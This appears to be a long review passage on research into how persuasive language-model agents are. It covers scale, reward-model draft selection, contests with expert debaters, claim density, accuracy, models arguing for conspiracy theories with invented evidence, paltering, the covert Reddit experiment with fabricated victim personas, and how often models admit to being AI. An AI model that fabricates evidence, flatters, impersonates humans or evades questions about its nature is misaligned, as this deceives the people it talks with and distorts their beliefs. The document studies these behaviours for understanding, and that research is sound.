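The researchers measured scale by the computation used in a model's initial training. They estimated the gain of 1.59 points by fitting a line to 17 models. The gain was slightly larger, at 1.83 points, among the open-weight models, all of which the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way.

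Commercial models did not reliably follow the fitted line. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), both of which were probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. As far as outsiders know, the two versions were the same size and differed only in their post-training. On the fitted line, a gain of 3.5 points would require more than a hundred times the computation.

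Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-term gains are more likely to come from post-training and prompting than from scale. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't mean scale was unimportant to past gains. Their largest model used roughly 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest, or 4.8 tenfold increases. The fitted line associates that difference with a gain of about 7.6 points.

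#### Reward models

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This method added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how far a recipient's opinion would move. At each turn the agent drafted 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

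For example, suppose a recipient whose support for the motorists' charge stands at 40 writes that they would be paying just to get to work. With four drafts instead of 12, the reward model's predictions might be:

| Draft reply | Predicted final support |
|---|---|
| Accepts the point and describes discounts for low earners | 45.2 |
| Tells of a commuter who switched to the bus | 44.6 |
| Cites the figure on air pollution | 43.1 |
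| Mentions that most residents back the charge | 42.0 |

The agent sends the reply about discounts. A draft picked at random would have an average predicted result of 43.7, so choosing this reply gains 1.5 points if the predictions are right.

Predictions of the drafts' effects will often be wrong. If the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with them, the expected gain from one choice is about ρ × σ × c, where c depends only on the number of drafts (1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20). With σ = 1 point and ρ = 0.3, choosing from 12 drafts gains about half a point. Writing eight more drafts raises that gain by only 15%, so better predictions or more varied drafts would help more.

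Variety may also explain why the reward model did so much less for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training makes a model's drafts more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. In their preprint, the method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator without access to the best models could therefore make up much of the difference, but would first need a reward model, and training one takes tens of thousands of conversations with real people.

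The reward model only partly shares the short horizon of the agent that cites the pollution figure. It learned to predict the effect on the recipient from the conversation so far, so it could in principle reward a useful question. But it compared single replies and, unlike PersuGPT's training, did not simulate how the conversation might continue after each one.

#### Prompts and personal information

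Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. One told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, for arguments that fit the other person's moral values, or for "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective. It raised claim density but lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. The prompts for moral arguments and deep canvassing did worse than giving no strategy.

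One prompt described all the strategies and let the model use any or none of them. If models were good at judging which approach suited which person, this prompt should have worked best. But it gained at most 1.37 points over the basic prompt, compared with 2.29 for the instruction to always use evidence. So these models would have done better to follow that instruction than to choose their own strategy, although later models may have better judgement.

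Giving the models personal information about recipients helped only slightly, adding no more than a point with any of the three methods tested. These ranged from including the recipient's starting opinion and reasons in the prompt to training a reward model on details such as age, education and party. All the models could still learn about recipients by talking with them, so the results measure only the added benefit of having this information beforehand, not the full benefit of adapting to the recipient.

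#### Everything at once

A real campaign would combine whatever worked. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of AI model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the average effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 for initial opponents across all conditions. An effect of 26.1 points is enough to take many opponents past the midpoint, at least for as long as it lasts.

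### Training stages

In the *Science* study, the reward model worked and supervised fine-tuning did not, but a later experiment seems to show the reverse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared one small open-weight model at three successive stages of training: first on conspiracy writing, then on persuasive arguments, and finally with preference optimisation, which makes a model favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

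They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Participants read a text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, and stated their opinion before and after. The study involved no conversation. All the texts except the neutral ones drew on a profile of the reader.

| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion |
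|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| After conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| After persuasive fine-tuning as well | 0.178 |
| After preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

The changes are in units of the study's own rating scale. Persuasive fine-tuning added 0.30 standard deviations to the effect of conspiracy training alone, and preference optimisation added another 0.03, which was not significant.

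The conflict with *Science* is smaller than it looks, because the two fine-tuned models had different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models tuned for ordinary conversation, which could already argue a case when told to. A model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites had more to learn from examples of good arguments. The two studies' other methods also differ, since a reward model picks among drafts during the conversation, while preference optimisation changes the model that writes them. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same collection as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have learned little new in the last stage.

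Their sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest gain. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. If changes in opinion in the *Science* experiments had a standard deviation of 20 points, the reward model's 2.32 points would be about 0.12 standard deviations, well inside that range.

The result for GPT-4 is harder to accept. It had instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader, yet it did no better than neutral text, while in the *Science* experiments a message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points. A supplementary analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues also puts GPT-4 ahead of neutral text at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the two having equal averages. They did not register their analysis plan in advance. The gain from persuasive fine-tuning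 seems reliable, since both the averages and the supplementary analysis show it, but it applies to written texts by one unusual model. It doesn't show whether such training helps an agent decide what to say after a recipient has objected.

### How close this comes to persuasion on any topic

In private chats about policy questions that people have written about at length, models have largely achieved what Shaikh wanted. The *Science* models argued for hundreds of positions without the stock of arguments that her program needed. This ability comes mostly from the enormous amount of text they learned from, and much less from skill in choosing what to say. Open-weight models moved opinion by 7.3 points without a reward model to select their replies, and adding one increased the effect by 2.3 points. ToMAP's training with simulated recipients shows that a small model can gain a lot from learning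 what to address, but so far only when persuading other models.

The topics ranged widely, but Hackenburg and colleagues removed poll topics that named individuals or made sense only in Britain. They therefore did not test whether a model could persuade people that a particular candidate is honest or that a particular street should lose its parking spaces. If the model knew nothing about the street, the operator would have to supply traffic counts and planning documents, much as PersuaBot's designers supplied websites. Choosing a brand of paper towels, one of Shaikh's examples, is also a different task from judging a policy.

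An average over 707 positions can hide failures on some of them. Ten of the positions took up a whole round of the first experiment, so most of the others had fewer than 130 each of the about 91,000 conversations. That is too few to be confident which positions the models made no difference on. Dalmiere and colleagues found large differences even among ten issues. Averaged over all their texts, opinion moved by 0.225 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico but by only 0.017 on whether social networks make people stupid, perhaps because readers had more experience of social networks.

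The reward model is less clearly general than the models it assisted, because its training conversations covered the same positions on which the researchers later tested it. It may have learned that certain arguments work on rail fares or defence spending, and might choose less well on an issue absent from its training. Holding back some of the positions during training would have shown whether it does.

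Shaikh's agent also had to choose messages for three people at once, while PersuGPT, PersuaBot and the *Science* models each had only one person to persuade. In a group, S is the sum of several people's shifts, and a message that wins over one person may put off another. For example, a reply about discounts for low earners could reassure the driver who mentioned the cost but annoy a better-paid colleague who would have to pay full price.

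## Why the messages persuade and whether they are true

In the 2025 *Science* experiments, the instruction that made the AI most persuasive was to use facts and evidence. It was unclear whether the facts worked because of their quality or their number, and whether they had to be true. The best evidence about quantity comes from a later contest between AI and human experts, in which researchers also tested an AI that had to write as little and as slowly as a person.

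### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 recipients. In the first three, recipients rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged text messages with a person or a model without being told which, and rated the position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about nonpolitical topics. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

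The researchers sought out people who might win. They ran a three-week tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete, and 87 took part. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

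| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
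| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, same prizes, choice of topics, eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, plus eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the AI had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. The coaching tool let debaters argue against the AI, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their messages became 19% longer, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

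Even the most persuasive individuals don't seem to have matched the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, so it may somewhat understate how persuasive the best debaters were. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

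The AI's lead was 8.7 points among recipients who began fairly opposed to the position (at the 25th percentile of support) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Supporters have less room to move up a 100-point scale, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is especially good at persuading opponents.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in how persuasive models and people are. It pooled only seven studies, all with older models.

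Some of the contest's rules may have helped the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in text, and they couldn't start typing until the recipient had replied. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste. The persuaders were also strangers to the recipients, and an AI that beats a stranger may not beat a friend or a family doctor.

### Donations, and opinions months later

In the fourth experiment, recipients could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more.

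This is better evidence than a rating scale, because people gave up real money. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary giving. The firm's records support the objection. It had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and someone who gives 20 pence of an unexpected bonus may not be willing to give £36 of their savings. Canvassers also normally talk to people, so they may have been less persuasive when typing.

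In September 2026, the researchers asked everyone the same questions again. The 2,782 people who replied from the first three experiments had had their conversations five to ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

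An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, but it's hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers, because recipients would have had to remember what the researchers wanted. It's less clear that the AI's effect lasts better than a person's. The AI kept about a seventh of its original effect and the human persuaders about a twentieth, but given the margin of error, the human persuaders could have kept a quarter.

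### The speed limit test

The AI's replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and began almost instantly. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version wait about 92 seconds before each reply, roughly as long as the debaters took, and write about as much as they did. The models often didn't keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day to bring the average length close to the debaters'.

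The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7). Recipients rated it about 12 points out of 100 lower than the ordinary AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, which were the largest drops. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

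The limit also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The researchers compared the number of claims, which they call claim density, with persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, each with one type of persuader or model. Claim density, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

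The fit is very close, but it doesn't show that making more claims causes more persuasion. The 13 points are group averages, and anything else that rises with the number of claims would fit nearly as well. The researchers assigned the speed limit at random, but it changed length, delay and the number of claims at once. A recipient who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may lose interest, whatever the sentences contain. In a model that included both, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasive effect than the number of words, which makes length alone a less likely explanation. Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's lead, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

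The debaters' results are a slight problem for the claim-density account. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. A line drawn from the uncoached debaters to the ordinary AI would put the slowed AI roughly two points ahead, slightly more than the margin of error allows. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or had some other advantage that partly made up for making so few. The researchers' own analysis weakly supports this. With the slowed AI included, people came out 1.4 points ahead of AI at an equal number of claims, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

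### Three ways that more claims could persuade

Suppose an agent makes 37 claims in favour of a charge on cars entering a city centre, and the recipient becomes more favourable to the charge. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

Each claim might persuade a little, so that the recipient becomes slightly more favourable after learning about air pollution, then bus times, then road accidents. Or most of the claims might do nothing, but one of them, say that night workers are exempt, answers the recipient's main worry, and an agent that makes 37 claims is more likely to include it than one that makes five. Or the recipient might hardly take in the individual claims and conclude that a case with so many claims must be strong.

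If the right claim persuades recipients, the agent could drop the other 36 with little loss, but if the number of claims persuades them, it could replace those 36 with weak ones. An experiment could test this by keeping message length fixed and randomly varying the number and relevance of the claims. The answer matters beyond the design of agents because only a recipient who changes their mind over the exemption, rather than the number of claims, has responded to a reason.

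Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to such a test by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. They asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to think of the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them made no detectable difference.

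So facts matter a lot, at least for conspiracy theories, although the instruction that removed them also removed sources and reasoned rebuttals. The number of facts seems to matter less. When the researchers asked for short replies, the model wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, which was if anything a larger drop than before.

This result is only just compatible with the speed limit test. Short replies reduced the number of claims from 26 to 18, a much smaller drop than the speed limit's 37 to 12. If the slowed AI's 4.2-point loss came entirely from making fewer claims, the smaller drop should produce a loss of about 1.5 points. The estimate for short replies ranges from 1.5 points weaker than the standard version to 6.9 points stronger, so a loss of that size is at the very edge of the range.

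In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's theory had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. That fits the idea that people need the right counterevidence more than a lot of it. If someone believes the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, a single fact can answer that reason. Opinions about a car charge usually depend on several considerations and how much weight a person gives each, so more claims may be useful there.

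Human persuaders don't seem likely to do better by using more stories and questions. In the contest with AI, they reported relying more on stories, the recipient's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

### Whether recipients notice false claims

An agent can make 37 claims quickly whether or not they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from the conversations and check them against web searches. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 versus 0.75), the opposite of what would be expected if people responded mainly to good information.

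Recipients also rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Recipients felt they had learned a lot from false claims as often as from true ones. This isn't surprising, since 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, including the recipient's typing time, and few people could check even one claim at that rate.

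Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, so it's hard to say when someone has ended up wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) therefore used questions that do have one, mostly about physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants never found out the correct answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after every conversation, the wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%.

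So people can learn to distrust an unreliable adviser, but only if they find out that it was wrong. Someone who comes to support the car charge because of a false figure will probably never find out. Even after feedback showed that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, it persuaded people 61% of the time on a final question, which the researchers had chosen because the participants were unsure about it.

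Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the participant was the strategy most associated with success. Their questions had little to do with politics, and an adviser may flatter people most when the conversation is already going well. Still, counting claims misses some of what happens in a conversation, such as flattery.

### How accurate the persuaders are

In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from about 80% to 60% when researchers told it to focus on facts, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate. An operator that looked only at opinion change would have no reason to prefer the accurate models.

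### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most conspiracy theories have few true facts in their favour, unlike a policy such as a car charge, so researchers can use them to test whether an agent needs true facts to persuade people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its likelihood between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

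The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was on average no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. OpenAI's safeguards rarely stopped the standard model from arguing for the theories, which it did in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, people said the model that argued for the theory made stronger arguments and told them more that they hadn't heard before. The novelty is easy to explain, because a model can invent evidence that nobody has heard before.

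Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often than arguing against it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The conversations in favour mostly convinced people that the theory might have some truth to it, while some of the conversations against led people to abandon it.

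There was no control group, but in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, people who talked with an AI about an unrelated subject moved by only 1.4 points. Choosing people who were unsure is probably a bigger limitation. It allowed a fair comparison between the two directions, but a convinced sceptic might be much harder to persuade.

#### Requiring accuracy

In the third experiment, a sentence in the prompt cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. One reason is that in 14.8% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it started by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief then fell by 14.4 points.

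When the model did cooperate, it was also less persuasive, achieving about 64% of its earlier effect. Clearly false claims had fallen from 22.8% to 5.9% of the claims supporting the theory, so most of what remained was accurate. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an agent could pass a fact-check by correctly saying that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and still let the recipient wrongly conclude that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme.

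#### Four newer models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four more recent models. Each had permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

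GPT-5.2 declined to promote the conspiracy theory in 15.6% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%, so an operator who deployed it to spread the theory would on average have reduced belief in it. The other three models could evidently have behaved the same way if their providers had trained them to. Their results give no sign that lying more makes an agent more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect of the three, and the share of its claims that were false was about half that of the other two. With only three models, though, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

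#### Corrections and sharing

The researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have misled them, then had them talk with a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So an opinion an agent has just created isn't hard to undo, at least when the correction arrives within minutes, addresses each claim and comes with an admission of deceit. An operator who spreads false claims on purpose won't provide such a correction.

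People were also more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish it. When the models argued against the theory, the percentage of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the percentage rose by less than nine points for each model, and neither rise was statistically significant. Perhaps people worry about looking foolish in public. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs that an agent creates in private will spread less than the changes in belief suggest.

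### Informed or overwhelmed

If agents persuade with facts, people who talk with them might end up knowing more, even if they don't change their minds. In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford finds the research reassuring for a similar reason. He also sets out the pessimistic view, in which political sides compete to find facts that suit them and make them up if they can't find any. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out which ones matter.

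Good evidence supports the hopeful view. In *Just the Facts*, removing evidence and argument cut the effect by about two thirds, while making the model colder and less chatty did not detectably reduce it. People who changed their minds mostly gave facts and logic as the reason. Even beliefs that people considered very important to their worldview shifted by about eight points when the model could offer evidence. These results do not fit the idea that believers in conspiracy theories are immune to argument.

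In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that experiments like these can't show whether people are weighing evidence or deferring to a machine they assume knows best. They read transcripts from an earlier experiment by Costello's group and found participants who resisted because they thought the AI was gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." An average change in belief hides such differences. Deference seems to play some part. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, added about two points to the effect. But people with below-average trust still changed their beliefs by more than ten points, so deference can't explain most of the effect.

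The worry about volume has less direct support. If people had accepted the AI's claims without thinking them through, their new opinions should have faded faster than opinions formed in slower conversations with people, but they don't seem to have. Nobody directly measured whether recipients were overwhelmed, though. A better test would quiz them a week later on which claims were true and ask them for the best argument on the other side. People who had learned from the conversation should do better on this test than people who had merely been impressed by it.

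The hopeful and pessimistic views are compatible, because people can respond to evidence and still be unable to tell whether it's genuine. In that case, what they learn depends mostly on the operator and the provider. The accuracy instruction and GPT-5.2's behaviour show that providers can do a lot to reduce outright falsehoods. Providers can also slow an agent down. The AI that made a third as many claims kept about 70% of its persuasive effect, so an operator could give recipients time to think with a moderate loss of persuasive effect. An operator in a close campaign would have little reason to accept that loss unless the other side had to do the same.

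Omissions are harder to deal with than false claims. An agent could give a driver 37 accurate claims in favour of the car charge and leave out a study showing that traffic moved to the poorer suburbs. The driver would learn more about one side of the question and might become more confident than the full evidence justifies. A reviewer would have to know the subject well enough to notice what was missing, which takes much more work than checking the claims the agent made.

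## Persuading openly as a machine

People who knew that a campaign had briefed the agent would at least expect it to leave things out. Whether they know this depends on what the operator discloses. The operator can disclose the agent's identity (that it is a machine), its intent (that it is trying to change their opinion), and its sponsor (who chose its viewpoint). An operator can make one of these disclosures without the others. For example, an agent that argues for taller buildings could admit to being a program and still pose as a neutral source on housing. It could also say that it is trying to persuade people without saying whether a tenants' union or a property developer is paying for it.

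### Does it help to seem human?

Shaikh didn't require her agent to pass for human, but an early experiment seemed to suggest that passing would help. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot ask 790 people to give some of their $2 fee to Save the Children. Its name appeared beside every message as either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The label hardly affected whether people thought they were talking with a person. Of those who saw "(bot)", 36% thought so, compared with 34% of those who saw only the name.

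People who took Jessie for a human had about one and a half times the odds of donating. But the researchers couldn't assign that belief at random. A smooth conversation, in which Jessie didn't misunderstand their answers, may have made people more likely both to think it was human and to donate. When Shi and colleagues kept only the people who believed the label, those who saw "(bot)" donated less often. That comparison isn't random either, because it kept about 64% of one group and 34% of the other. The people least likely to donate had seen plain "Jessie" and suspected a program, which hints that people donate less when they catch an agent passing as human.

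Later researchers avoided much of this problem by giving everyone the same language model and changing only what they told people about it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants they would be talking with an AI and others they would be talking with an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about five, with no significant difference between the AI and expert labels. A more human style of writing made no detectable difference either.

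Calling the AI an "expert" didn't reliably hide that it was an AI. In their closing comments, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Labels on written messages have about as little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying student athletes. The message raised support by 9.7 points on average. The effect was about one point smaller among people who thought an AI had written the message than among those who thought a human policy expert had, and chance could easily explain the gap. The experiment rules out a gap of more than about three points, but not a smaller one. The researchers also chose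 policies on which few people had firm views, so a label might matter more on a subject that already divides people.

Studies that ask people to rate arguments often find a larger penalty for AI labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI rather than human. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave fallacious comments an average rating for logic of 3.35 when they thought a human had written them, 2.48 when they thought an AI had, and 2.35 when there was no label. Compared with no label, the human label made bad reasoning look better, and the AI label didn't lower ratings. If opinions follow ratings, which they often don't, an agent with weak arguments has the most to gain from passing as human.

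#### Two results that disagree

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was clearly more persuasive when people were told it was human. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that the researchers introduced either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Relative to a control group, participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the "AI" and 13.8 points with the "human".

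The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to see a machine as neutral. Participants rated the "AI" as less neutral, and this statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The reported gap may be too large, because Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a person, roughly a third of that group. If the doubters changed their minds only as much as people in the AI group did, the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about four.

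*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking with an AI than with a person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but in both cases a language model argued against their position. Those who thought it was an AI also argued back less. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

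These people are right about persuasive agents. But a homeowner who doesn't bother to ask about drains won't find out that the agent has no good answer.

The two findings may be compatible. Someone who thinks an agent is a machine may trust it less but argue with it less, and these reactions push their opinion in opposite directions. Trust probably matters more for medical claims, which few people can check, than for claims about the best time to exercise, which people can judge from experience. On most policy questions the two reactions might roughly cancel out. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their participants, their models and how they presented the "human".

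#### What an agent would give up to pass

Persuasive language models are usually easy to recognise. Jones and colleagues ran experiments with advisers who were sometimes wrong, and 94% of people who talked with an AI identified it correctly. People who talked with a human did no better than guessing, and 53% of them thought the adviser was an AI. Human advisers were about as persuasive with people who mistook them for an AI as with people who recognised them as human.

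The traits that reveal an agent as a machine may also make it persuasive. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI that had to write short, slow replies seemed more human but was less persuasive. An agent designed to pass as a person in a text chat might lose persuasiveness in a similar way, and the evidence on labels gives little reason to expect that seeming human would make up for the loss.

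### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

A University of Zurich team used GPT-4o to write comments for anonymous accounts that passed as human on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for how often they changed people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments on similar posts, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

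The accounts used identities invented to suit the argument, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

People condemned the experiment mainly because the team had deceived users who had never agreed to take part. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. The invented identities made the deception worse, because some users had discussed painful subjects with someone they believed was a fellow victim or a professional. The team dropped the study after the backlash.

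Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but finds it more realistic for that reason, since anyone who wants to manipulate people at scale won't ask for their consent either. That is fair, but the result doesn't show how much the disguise contributed, because there were no matching accounts that admitted to being programs. Ordinary users are also easy to outperform, since many of them write a quick reply and move on, while an agent can write a full argument every time.

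The disguise let the accounts give false testimony. A program that admits it is a program can report what survivors of abuse have said and cite a source, but it can't claim to be a survivor. Such a claim is hard to check and feels cruel to question. Shi and colleagues' chatbot had done something similar on a smaller scale. It reused sentences from earlier conversations between people, and in one exchange it said it wondered what it would do if it were raising its kids in Syria.

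Facts worked better than stories and analogies against conspiracy theories, so an honest agent may lose little persuasiveness by not inventing personal experiences on questions such as housing. It might lose more on a subject like sexual violence, where people give a lot of weight to what victims say.

### Will a model admit to being a machine?

If an operator doesn't label a chat agent as a machine, people have to ask whether it is one. The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (2026) asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say next if they weren't sure whether they were talking with a human. They asked directly in only 31% of their 3,152 replies. In others, they asked whether the other party was married, suggested a video call, or told it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. In more than a third of the replies, they didn't try to find out at all. People asked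 directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question might offend a real match.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models that were playing roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. They hadn't told the models to hide anything, but the share of replies in which the model admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and OpenAI's models ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so someone who gets an evasive answer might do well to rephrase the question.

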